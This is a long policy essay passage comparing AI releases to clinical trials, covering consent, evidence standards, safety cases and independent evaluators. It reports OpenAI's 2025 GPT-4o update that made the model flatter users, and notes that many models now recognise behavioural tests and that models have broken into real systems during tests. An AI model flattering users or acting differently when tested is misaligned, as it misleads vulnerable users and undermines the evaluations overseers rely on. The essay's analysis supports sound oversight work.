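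Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause in AI development could do more harm than good. Developers might move their work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously fast once it ended. Bostrom finds it less risky for the leading developer to slow down and use up its lead, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. It would also be short, since the leader may be only months ahead.

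### Objections to the timing model

The 97% threshold assumes that any launch that does not kill everyone will extend life expectancy to 1,400 years. Suppose such a launch has only a 10% chance of doing so and otherwise leaves life expectancy at 40. The average after a safe launch is then 176 years, and the break-even risk falls to 77%. If the chance is 1%, the break-even risk is 25%. Bostrom varies the size of the benefit but does not estimate the probability that it will fail to arrive. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter says that only the very rich might receive the new medicine. Others point out that medical research might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify a longer wait, and models a sharp fall in death rates before the launch, but does not estimate how likely that fall is.

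The model also counts only people who are already alive. If everyone died, the loss counted would be their remaining years, not the lives of future generations who would never exist. Bostrom states this restriction openly. In 2003, he had shown that counting future generations could justify very long delays if they reduced the risk of extinction. One commenter compared the restriction to advising someone who doesn't mind killing others to live longer.

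Bostrom replies that the paper examines one moral view among several and that nobody should treat it as the final answer. People can reasonably give some weight to the interests of the living and some to future generations. Bostrom adds that governments, which spend far more on present citizens than on the distant future, come closer to the paper's view than to one that counts all possible people equally. The critics rightly answer that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. Most parents would think it a terrible loss if their children were the last generation, even if those children lived long and happy lives.

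Even a modest concern for future generations can make the best delay much longer. Another commenter reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to protect those generations. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. On the model's assumptions, the longer delay cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%, but about a quarter of the people alive today would die before the launch. The 10% sacrifice is arbitrary, and people who differ over how much to give up will still want very different launch dates.

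D'Alembert complained that Bernoulli's averages ignored how people feel about an immediate risk of death, and the mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes a similar complaint about Bostrom. Haggstrom thinks that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a thousand-year life, would reject even 1% and find the question absurd. Haggstrom cites no survey, so this is a guess, but Bostrom has no survey showing the opposite either. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, and suggests that the wish to protect grandchildren, which favours waiting, may roughly balance the wish to save ageing parents, which favours haste.

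Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent". Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Haggstrom asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery comparison is weakest here, because a failed launch would also kill the people who had refused, whereas an operation risks only the life of a patient who can refuse it.

When a commenter raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that an analysis of the risks can help whoever ends up deciding about AI, just as it can help a patient who makes the final decision about surgery. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle who should decide. Bostrom expects that the actual process will probably not be the most legitimate one.

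## Consent, fairness and responsibility

Deploying an intervention that does more good than harm on average can still wrong the people it harms, especially if nobody asked them or if others got the benefit. Unlike doctors, who can ask each patient before a trial, AI developers can't ask everyone a new model might affect, so they need some other justification for exposing people to unmeasured risks.

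### Equipoise

A doctor who lets chance choose a patient's treatment seems to break the duty to give that patient the best care. The best-known reply is Freedman's *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987). Many writers had assumed that a doctor could enrol patients only while the evidence for the two treatments was exactly balanced, a standard that hardly any trial could meet. Investigators propose a trial because something already suggests that the new treatment is better. Even if the evidence were balanced at the start, the first pair of patients adds as much evidence as the last, so the earliest results could upset the balance. One trial of breast cancer treatments closed because it enrolled too few patients, largely because the doctors running it already preferred one of the treatments.

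Freedman proposed a weaker requirement, clinical equipoise. Investigators may start a trial if informed experts disagree about which treatment is better, or soon will, and if the results are likely to settle the matter. A doctor with a strong preference can still take part if competent colleagues prefer the other treatment. Suppose half of a country's surgeons recommend one operation and half recommend another. A patient's treatment already depends on which surgeon the patient sees, so choosing the operation by coin toss makes nobody worse off on average. Freedman adds that a doctor's hunch has no moral weight, because society licenses doctors for knowledge their profession has tested.

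Requiring trials to produce useful results rules out many small ones. The Bellevue trial of oxygen for premature babies, for example, was far too small to show whether restricting oxygen was safe. Requiring experts to disagree about a treatment before it is tested rules out trials of quack remedies that no expert supports, but it can also block needed trials when experts agree on the basis of poor evidence. If nearly every doctor in 1950 thought extra oxygen was good for premature babies, applying this requirement strictly would have forbidden the trials that showed it was blinding them. Experts' agreement should count only as far as they can give good evidence for it.

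### The doctor's best guess

Bioethics Today's *Randomized Trials are Deeply Offensive* quotes the lawyer George Annas's objection that "randomization always deprives research subjects of the judgment of their physician". Marquis argues in *How to Resolve an Ethical Dilemma Concerning Randomized Clinical Trials* that patients expect a doctor's best judgement, just as doctors expect it from a lawyer or tax adviser. A doctor's experience, conversations with colleagues and reading of non-randomised studies provide weaker evidence than a trial. But all good doctors rely on this evidence when no trial is running, so it would be strange if it became worthless once a trial opened.

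Marquis nevertheless supports trials. A doctor can recommend one treatment and, in the same conversation, offer the patient a place in a trial that compares it with another. Patients can't give informed consent to a treatment unless they know the reasonable alternatives, and the trial is usually one of them, so Marquis concludes that doctors often have a duty to offer it. Some patients who hear their doctor's preference will refuse to join, which may slow the trial, but the doctor can also explain that early results often make a treatment look better than it is. Freedman likewise thought that a doctor might have to disclose a firm preference, and that patients who trusted that preference were entitled to decline the trial.

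The legal scholar Deborah Hellman raised the problem that experts may disagree about two treatments in general even when it is obvious which one suits a particular patient. Evans and London (2006) reply that doctors should apply equipoise to each patient separately. In their view, a doctor must not offer a patient the trial if one drug's side effects would worsen the patient's other illness and no expert would prescribe it to that patient. Doctors in the RECOVERY trial judged patients separately in this way when they ruled out drugs for individual patients.

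Some critics would drop equipoise altogether. In a debate published as *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?* (Hey, London and colleagues, 2017), Annette Rid and Franklin Miller argue that research need not follow the rules of medical care. They have a point when little is at stake. A volunteer might reasonably go without a proven hay fever pill for a week to help test a new one, even though every expert would agree the pill is better than nothing. When the illness is dangerous, equipoise protects patients who might not understand what they were giving up.

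Under equipoise, random assignment does not deprive patients of care known to be better, but researchers still need consent. The SUPPORT dispute showed that two treatments can be equally defensible and still have different risks that a parent would want to know about.

### The double standard

The paediatrician Richard Smithells remarked in 1975 that he could prescribe a drug for every one of his patients without asking anyone, but had to get permission if only half of them were to receive it. Chalmers (2007) quotes the remark in *The “double standard” in consent* and limits the complaint to treatments already in routine use. The complaint doesn't apply to the first test of a new drug in humans, or to studies that withhold a treatment known to work, such as the Tuskegee study, in which American government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

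Such abuses explain why research has stricter rules. An investigator wants to help future patients and may neglect the present ones, who often mistake research for personal treatment. But ordinary doctors have mixed motives too. Chalmers suggests that a single standard of consent for research and treatment would sometimes require a surgeon to tell patients, "The more of these operations I do, the more I earn." Wilson and Hunter (2010) point out in *Research Exceptionalism* that many activities outside research appear at least as risky and face much less regulation.

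Strict research rules can also harm patients by delaying answers. A trial of caffeine in more than 2,000 premature babies took a year longer than planned. According to Testing Treatments' *Information and consent*, a British ethics committee insisted on warning parents that caffeine could cause fits, although doctors had seen fits only after a tenfold overdose. Parents whose babies received caffeine in ordinary care would probably not have heard the warning. *Research ethics committees* adds that extra requirements may tempt doctors to introduce new treatments without studying them.

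The double standard between research and clinical practice could be addressed without telling trial patients less. Harris and Naylor (2014), in *Double standards in clinical practice ethics*, note that surgeons can adopt a new hip replacement technique without an ethics committee's approval, but need approval to follow their patients systematically and publish the results. They would relax the rules for low-risk research, tighten them for practice and require hospitals to measure outcomes. They consider it unethical not to measure an intervention's outcomes.

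The history of drugs for irregular heartbeat shows why trial results should be published. In a 1980 trial of one such drug, more patients died in the group that received it. The investigators put this down to chance, the company dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and nobody published the result until 1993. By the late 1980s, according to an estimate Chalmers cites, similar drugs were killing about as many people each year as the total number of Americans who died in the Vietnam War. The estimate is rough, and one small trial might not have changed practice, but publishing it would have taken little effort. Recording outcomes is not enough, however, and Freeman's records of thousands of lobotomies misled people because he had no comparison group.

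AI is also subject to a double standard. A university researcher normally needs an ethics committee's approval to give a chatbot to half of a group of volunteers, but a company can release a new version to all its users without asking any committee.

### The right to try

In 2018 the United States passed the Right to Try Act, which lets patients with life-threatening diseases ask a company for a drug that has completed only its first stage of human testing. The patients must have run out of approved treatments and be unable to join a trial. They must also give written consent, but neither the FDA nor an ethics committee has to approve the request.

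Supporters of the US Right to Try Act argue that dying people should decide which risks to take with their own bodies. That is a good reason to let them take experimental drugs, but critics doubt that the Act helps them get any. The FDA was already granting about 99% of such requests under an older programme, expanded access. Drug companies were more often the obstacle, and the Act does not require them to supply anything. A drug can qualify under the Act after completing only a first-stage trial. These trials typically involve a few dozen people and mainly look for a safe dose, and only about one in ten drugs that enter them wins approval.

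*The Role of Physicians in Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs* describes a Dutch survey of 90 doctors in which 41% chose safety as an important reason not to seek an unapproved drug, 39% chose false hope and 26% chose the lack of systematic data collection. The American Right to Try Act does little to improve data collection. Companies send the FDA a yearly summary, and the agency generally may not count a bad outcome against the drug unless it considers the outcome critical to judging safety. The Act also protects companies and doctors from most lawsuits. The patient therefore accepts nearly all the risk, and later patients learn little from the result. Lawmakers could have kept the patient's freedom to choose and still required the doctor to report every outcome.

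### Interventions that nobody can decline

A dying patient can refuse an experimental drug, but someone who lives beside a new chemical plant can't refuse the risk of an explosion, and a hospital can't opt out of facing criminals with better hacking tools. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* considers employees, who may be able to avoid an employer's new AI system only by leaving their jobs.

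In their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a social experiment, because people discover many of a technology's effects only by using it. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) applies the idea to any technology with little operating experience. So a new bridge of a familiar design is not an experiment. Nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but fifty years of experience provide little evidence about storing waste for 10,000 years.

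Calling a product launch an "experiment" can make it sound more careful than it is. A scientist controls the conditions and plans what to measure, but a company releasing a product may do neither. *Editors’ Overview* summarises the philosopher Peter Kroes’s argument that the usual idea of experimental control loses its meaning when the experiment includes society itself. Van de Poel accepts that releases are often experiments only by default, and wants them to be deliberate. He examined three codes for research on people and adapted their rules into 16 conditions.

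| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Try other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; monitor effects while protecting privacy; be able and willing to change or stop; contain risks as far as reasonable; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; don't weaken society's resilience |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
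| Respecting choice | Inform the people affected; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let the people affected influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Fairness | Exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection or ensure that they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it |

The conditions for avoiding harm are based on the assumption that nobody can foresee everything. Small steps limit the damage from a surprise, flexibility lets people correct the problem, and resilience helps them cope with whatever they failed to prevent. Clear responsibility matters more here than in a medical trial because a technology seldom has a single investigator in charge.

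Van de Poel requires only a reasonable expectation of benefit, since nobody can yet weigh benefits against risks accurately. Almost any product can meet this condition, a weakness it shares with the FDA's emergency standard for drugs that "may be effective". Van de Poel's conditions can also conflict. For example, scaling up slowly limits harm but keeps a useful technology from people who need it. Van de Poel offers the conditions as a framework for argument, not a checklist, and accepts that stronger moral reasons can override any of them.

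### Whether collective approval can replace consent

If everyone had to agree to a technology, each person would have a veto. If each of 10,000 residents independently had a 99.9% chance of accepting a new chemical plant, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about one in 22,000.

Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group with similar interests and exposure could consent on everyone's behalf, after receiving the information a rational person would need to decide. Van de Poel objects that they never say whether the group must be unanimous, and that the information may not exist. The missing information is less of an obstacle than he thinks. The first volunteers to take a new drug also face unknown effects, and they can knowingly accept that uncertainty if the investigators admit how little they know.

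Van de Poel prefers approval by a democratically legitimate body, but a majority can treat a minority badly. Suppose 60 out of 100 people gain one unit each from a technology and the other 40 lose three each. The majority would vote for it, although the group would lose 60 units overall. The conditions on withdrawal, vulnerable people and compensation are meant to prevent this.

A vote works best as a substitute for consent when the voters are the people at risk and can change their minds later. Residents who vote for a local chemical plant can later vote to close it. If Americans voted to allow a powerful AI model, criminals could use it just as easily to attack Kenyans or Germans, who had no vote. Launching superintelligence might affect everyone and be impossible to reverse, so no national vote could substitute for consent to it.

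A legitimate body can also be wrong about the facts. New York City's health department had the authority to limit oxygen for premature babies, and its limit very probably contributed to deaths.

### Who decides how much evidence is enough

In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make moral judgements as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so someone must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a deadly poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

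Suppose releasing an unsafe AI model would do nine units of harm, and withholding a safe one would lose one unit of benefit. If *p* is the probability that the model is safe, the expected harm from releasing it is 9(1 − *p*) and the expected loss from withholding it is *p*. Releasing it is therefore better when *p* is above 90%.

Now suppose the developer would lose the whole unit by withholding a safe model, but would bear only a tenth of the harm from an unsafe one. The developer would expect to gain from release whenever *p* is above 0.9/1.9, or 47%. A developer that is 70% sure its model is safe would therefore expect to gain from releasing it, even though society as a whole would expect to lose. The developer and everyone else could disagree about the release even if they agreed completely about the test results.

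The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do. This would help, but Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that moral judgements enter earlier, when scientists classify their data. Pathologists who examined the livers of rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant, disagreed about which slides showed tumours. Counting doubtful slides as tumours raises the risk of overstating the danger but lowers the risk of missing it. People who grade AI models face the same choice when an answer is only arguably deceptive.

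Douglas argues that the consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence scientists demand, but are not evidence that a chemical is safe or dangerous. Scientists can publish their rules for doubtful cases so that someone with different priorities can recalculate the result.

### Who gains and who bears the harm

The people who took the first risks in medicine often had little choice. Maitland inoculated condemned prisoners, Boylston an enslaved servant and Watson abandoned children, while lobotomists operated on asylum patients. Excluding vulnerable people from research altogether is also unfair. Shepherd (2016) argues in *Research involving adults lacking capacity to consent* that it leads to poor care for people who cannot make their own decisions, because doctors lack good evidence about how to treat them. Premature babies can't consent either, and leaving them out of trials would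 have left doctors guessing about how to use oxygen.

Compensation can make an unequal risk fairer. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research, requires it for people harmed in a study. Smith's *Compensation for medical misadventure and drug injury* describes how New Zealand goes further with a no-fault scheme. People injured by medical mishaps or drugs can receive payment without proving negligence, and in return they largely give up the right to sue.

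Harms that add to a common problem are hard to compensate. Suppose a chatbot increased suicides among its users by 5%, from 20 to 21. The chatbot would have caused only about one of the 21 deaths. A civil court usually asks whether a product more likely than not caused the harm, so on these numbers alone every family would lose. Statistics alone could support their claims only if the chatbot more than doubled the suicide rate. A user's conversations with the chatbot might strengthen a particular case, but such records could not identify every death the chatbot had caused.

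A fund could instead pay each of the 21 families a twenty-first of a full award. If the developer financed the fund, it would bear the full cost of the harm and have less reason to release a model that was only 70% likely to be safe. But nobody could set the payments without first measuring the chatbot's effect on suicide, which would take an enormous trial. Money also can't compensate the dead, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions.

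### The GPT-4o update as an experiment

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, was an experiment in van de Poel's sense because nobody knew how hundreds of millions of people would respond to it. The update met about a third of his conditions for responsible experimentation.

| Result | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Met | Monitoring; ability to stop; flexibility; expected benefits; clear responsibility |
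| Partly met | Containing risks; scaling up; users' influence; withdrawal |
| Not met | Trying other ways to learn first; informing users; democratic approval; protecting vulnerable people; reversing or compensating for harm |
| Hard to judge | Resilience; fair sharing of hazards and benefits |

OpenAI did best on the conditions that helped it correct the mistake. It was clearly responsible for the update, and it noticed the problem and reversed the update within days. It released the update to a small share of users first, but measured mainly whether they liked it. Users could influence the outcome by complaining, and they could stop using ChatGPT, but those on the free service could not keep the old version.

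OpenAI's most avoidable failure was releasing the model without testing it for flattery or investigating its expert testers' doubts, both of which it could have done without exposing users. It also didn't announce the change in advance because it thought the change was too subtle, so people who found the chatbot unusually admiring had no reason to suspect an update. It gave no special protection to users who were ill or in distress, who had the most to lose from a chatbot that agreed with them. Restoring the old version could not undo the harm to anyone who had acted on the updated chatbot's replies, and OpenAI's account of the episode mentions no compensation.

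The lack of democratic approval is harder to count against OpenAI. No legislature could vote on every new version of ChatGPT. Legislators could approve general rules for updates, including which ones need outside review and what users must be told, but no such rules covered this update.

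## What evidence to require before an AI system is released

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, without having to prove anything about it to a regulator. Lawmakers who want to change this must decide what developers should have to show before a release, and whether they may release a model while its effects are still unknown.

### Four standards

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of neural networks, wants an approval system for AI like the FDA's for drugs. Hinton says convincing the FDA takes a drug company about a billion dollars' worth of work. He thinks AI should face at least that requirement, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026). Under such a system, a model whose effects nobody knows would stay off the market. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the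 risks of AI, published a similar proposal on 4 December 2026. Its *AI Threat Prevention Act* would require independent safety testing before use or release and ban the most dangerous systems.

The opposite standard allows a release unless someone can show that the model does harm. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to apply existing laws to particular uses of AI, industry by industry. He considers testing models before developers use them to build successors more practical than banning self-improving AI, but asks who would decide that a model was safe enough. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also oppose early limits on models themselves. According to Gao (2026) in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, they argue that openly published models increase competition and help people defend their computers.

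Conditional release is a compromise that lets a developer release a model on limited evidence if the developer then measures its effects. Casper and colleagues (see below) favour rules that require companies to produce evidence, and California has adopted some such rules.

The fourth standard is a safety case, a structured written argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have promoted safety cases because a fixed list of tests soon goes out of date. The developer chooses the evidence, and a reviewer looks for gaps in the argument.

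### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. Governments that act on weak evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late to prevent harm from AI. A rule is itself an intervention, so lawmakers can make a mistake by adopting one or by withholding one. New York, for example, wrongly adopted a limit on oxygen for premature babies.

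In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn that demands for more evidence can be used to delay regulation. Tobacco companies called for further research long after scientists had linked smoking to cancer. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their products, and can decline to collect or publish it. If lawmakers refuse to act without that evidence, companies have a reason not to collect it. Casper and colleagues would therefore first require companies to register and document their models, report incidents and let outsiders study the models.

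In a 2024 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to justify burdensome restrictions, which would also do harm. Forecasters have no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. In one forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with outstanding records.

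Their argument is weaker for risks that have since materialised. Models have already broken into real organisations' systems during tests, though it is still uncertain how much damage such break-ins will do.

Much of the dispute goes away if different rules require different amounts of proof. Suppose a danger would do 100 units of harm if it is real. A duty to report incidents that imposes a burden of 0.2 units and prevents a tenth of the harm is worthwhile if the danger is more than 2% likely to be real. A ban that imposes a burden of 60 units and prevents all the harm is worthwhile only if the danger is more than 60% likely. Someone who thinks the danger is 30% likely should support the reporting duty and oppose the ban, at least until the reports come in.

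California has roughly followed this course. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI bill, partly because it lacked an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do, and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as intended to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials check the companies' claims.

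Collecting evidence can also become a way of putting off a decision. Lawmakers could guard against this by stating beforehand which findings would lead to a stricter rule. Otherwise a company can answer each new report by asking for another, as the tobacco companies did.

### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Doctors prescribe many drugs without fully understanding how they work. The philosopher Alex London has argued that machine learning is in the same position, because it relies on statistical associations, has little theory behind it and is hard to inspect. Medicine deals with this lack of understanding by running trials. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) concludes that the comparison suggests a research strategy for AI but does not prove that the strategy will work.

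A drug has a fixed composition and the FDA approves it for stated uses, but people use a general model to write software, plan meals, study chemistry and talk about suicide. Testing every use would be slow and would produce false alarms. Evaluators who checked a harmless model for 50 kinds of harm, with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm on each, would have a 72% chance of at least one.

Developers also change their models often. The FDA usually takes about ten months to review a new drug, after years of trials. If an AI review took ten months, then at the rate of progress METR estimates, the newest models at the end of the review would handle tasks about seven times as long as the newest models could at the start.

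The most serious difference is that a model can harm people who never use it. In a drug trial, side effects mostly happen to the participants, so investigators can count them. A trial of a model is unlikely to include criminals, and if one used the model to attack a hospital, the patients harmed would be in neither the treatment group nor the control group.

These differences between drugs and AI systems are matters of degree. American doctors write about a fifth of their prescriptions for uses the FDA has not approved, and heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. The FDA also regulates AI products made for specific medical purposes. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to such a product, including how the manufacturer will test each one. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. This could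 work for updates to a chatbot that gives advice on diabetes, but not for a new frontier model, because its developer can't list in advance what the model will be able to do.

Approving uses instead of models would make trials manageable. A company could sell a general assistant freely, but would need a trial before advertising it as a therapist. But users decide what to use an assistant for. A patient usually needs a doctor's prescription to get a drug for an unapproved purpose, while a teenager can start confiding in a homework assistant without asking anyone.

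Several practices from drug regulation don't depend on the product staying the same or having only one use. The company has to produce the evidence, and investigators choose the main outcome before they see the results. The FDA's own statisticians reanalyse the data from individual patients instead of relying on the company's summary. The agency can also order further studies after approval.

### The record of conditional approval

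The best-known system of conditional approval grew out of the AIDS epidemic. Patients were dying while trials ran, and campaigners demanded earlier access to drugs. In 1992 the FDA adopted a rule called accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company could sell a drug that improved a surrogate outcome "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, but then had to run a trial to confirm the benefit. This worked well for HIV, because drugs that suppressed the virus turned out to keep people alive.

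Cancer drugs have a weaker record. They often won approval because they shrank tumours, which does not always help patients live longer. In 2019 Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim examined 93 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs granted between 1992 and 2017. Later trials had shown longer survival in only 19 cases, or 20%. In another 19, the confirmatory trial had shown an improvement only in the same surrogate measure used for approval.

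Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years each, and published the results in 2024.

| Result | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trial showed longer survival or better quality of life | 20 | 43% |
| FDA granted full approval | 29 | 63% |
| Company withdrew the drug for this use | 10 | 22% |
| Still undecided | 7 | 15% |

The first row overlaps with the others. At least nine uses received full approval although no trial had shown that patients lived longer or better. Some of these drugs may still help, and patients got the effective ones years sooner. But many patients took drugs with serious side effects for years before anyone knew whether the drugs worked.

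Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, was the most disputed case. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. A later analysis found 22% slower decline at the high dose in one trial and no benefit in the other. None of the FDA's 11 outside advisers judged the evidence sufficient. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, because it removed the protein amyloid from the brain. In the trials, about 35% of patients on the high dose had developed brain swelling, usually without symptoms. The FDA gave Biogen about nine years to confirm a benefit, but Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 before finishing the trial meant to do so.

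Congress reformed the system in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, companies must report on the trial's progress every six months, and the agency can withdraw approval more quickly. Under the earlier procedure, the FDA did not withdraw Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, until 2023, even though a trial completed by 2019 had found that it did not work.

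A conditional system for AI would need much shorter deadlines. In the cancer study, seven uses were still undecided after a typical wait of about six years. An AI developer would replace its model many times in that period, so the duty to measure would have to pass from each model to its successor. Under accelerated approval, a company with a late trial usually went on selling its drug, so delay was profitable. Permission for an AI system could instead expire on a set date unless the developer had delivered its results, so that a late developer would lose its market.

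### Safety cases

British regulators began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI in 2024. A developer could argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would behave well even though it could do harm. Eventually a developer might also rely on the judgement of a trustworthy AI adviser. The argument that a model cannot cause a catastrophe gets harder to make as models improve, and the argument that it would behave well depends heavily on behavioural tests, which many models can now recognise.

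A developer who relies on safeguards to argue that a system is safe also has to show that they would not all fail together. Suppose the developer has three filters, each of which misses one attack in ten. If they fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through. Testing each filter separately would not reveal which is true, so a reviewer should ask for tests that attack the whole system.

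A long safety case can be worthless if its writers assume the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it believed the Nimrod was already safe. AI developers have the same incentive to treat a safety case as paperwork, so an outsider should be paid to look for flaws in it.

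*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a related document for AI that makes judgements about people. An institution would state exactly what it claims, give the evidence and limit the system's use to what that evidence supports. For example, an employer whose system accurately predicts how long people stay in a job would not be justified in rejecting an applicant as lazy, because people also leave jobs over bad conditions or better offers. If the evidence later failed, the institution would have to narrow the use, collect more evidence or reconsider past decisions, a plan that many safety cases lack.

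### What can be measured now

Researchers can already run randomised trials of AI use. In early 2025 METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed that it had made them about 20% faster. The result applies to those programmers and to tools that developers have since replaced, but it shows that users can misjudge how AI affects their work. Their impressions are often the only evidence a company has. When METR tried to repeat the study with newer tools, many programmers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, so the remaining tasks were probably the ones where AI helped least.

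*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such trials. For example, investigators should keep the same version of the model throughout and check whether people in the comparison group are secretly using AI. For new claims, the guidelines limit the chance of a false positive to 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. A trial would need about 70% more participants to meet this limit and keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect.

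People in a trial can also influence each other. If half of a class uses an AI tutor, those pupils may pass on what they learn to the rest. Investigators can avoid this by assigning whole classes to use the tutor or go without it, but pupils in the same class tend to have similar results, so each pupil provides less information. With classes of 25 and a typical correlation of 0.1 between classmates' results, the number of pupils needed rises by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. A trial that needed 600 pupils would need about 2,040.

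A staggered rollout can measure effects on whole communities. For example, a developer that plans to offer an AI tutor in 40 school districts could choose ten at random each term and compare all their pupils, including those who never use the tutor, with pupils in the districts still waiting. Every district would have the tutor by the fourth term, so the comparison would miss effects that take longer than three terms to appear. A rollout by district would also reveal little about cybercrime, because hackers can attack a district from anywhere.

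Systems that make predictions about people need a different test design, because the prediction can cause the result. If many employers use an algorithm that rates someone as a bad worker, that person may never get the chance to prove it wrong on the job. An article in Harvard Business Review (2021) proposes having the algorithm rate every applicant but using its ratings in only a random half of cases, while people decide the rest. If the low-rated applicants whom people hired do well, the algorithm is faulty.

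Measuring rare harms requires records of everyone exposed as well as reports of what went wrong. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. American companies must report certain crashes, but a company whose cars drive further can have more crashes even if its cars are safer. One study of the self-driving company Waymo improved on this by comparing crashes over 7.14 million miles with estimates for human drivers. That distance was still far too short to compare deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have about 0.09 over the distance studied. A company's cars would need to drive around 250 million miles without a fatal accident for it to be reasonably confident that their rate was lower.

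The same problem affects comparisons of chatbots. Suppose one service has 800 million users and 80 reports of serious harm, while another has 20 million users and 8 reports. The rates are 0.1 and 0.4 per million users, so the smaller service looks four times as dangerous. But if its users spend eight times as long in conversation, its rate per hour is only half as high. Its users may also be younger or more distressed to begin with. Developers should decide before release to record hours of use, users' ages where they are known, and the version of the model, because they can't reliably reconstruct these records after a scandal.

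### Outside evaluators

Developers hold most of the information needed to check their claims, and they still decide who sees it. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a defined area. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

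In its first major report under the Anthropic arrangement, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. An evaluator without inside access could hardly have reached these conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important point.

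The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is right, because evaluators with full access can still use poor tests. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science of evaluation and the field's independence. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to continue testing has a reason to avoid offending the company.

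A randomised trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, India, suggests how much an auditor's independence matters. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made these changes all at once, so the trial can't show which mattered most. Chimney readings are also much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model is deceptive.

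The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a similar separation. Federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, would assess models, and government agencies would make the final decision.

### The law in December 2026

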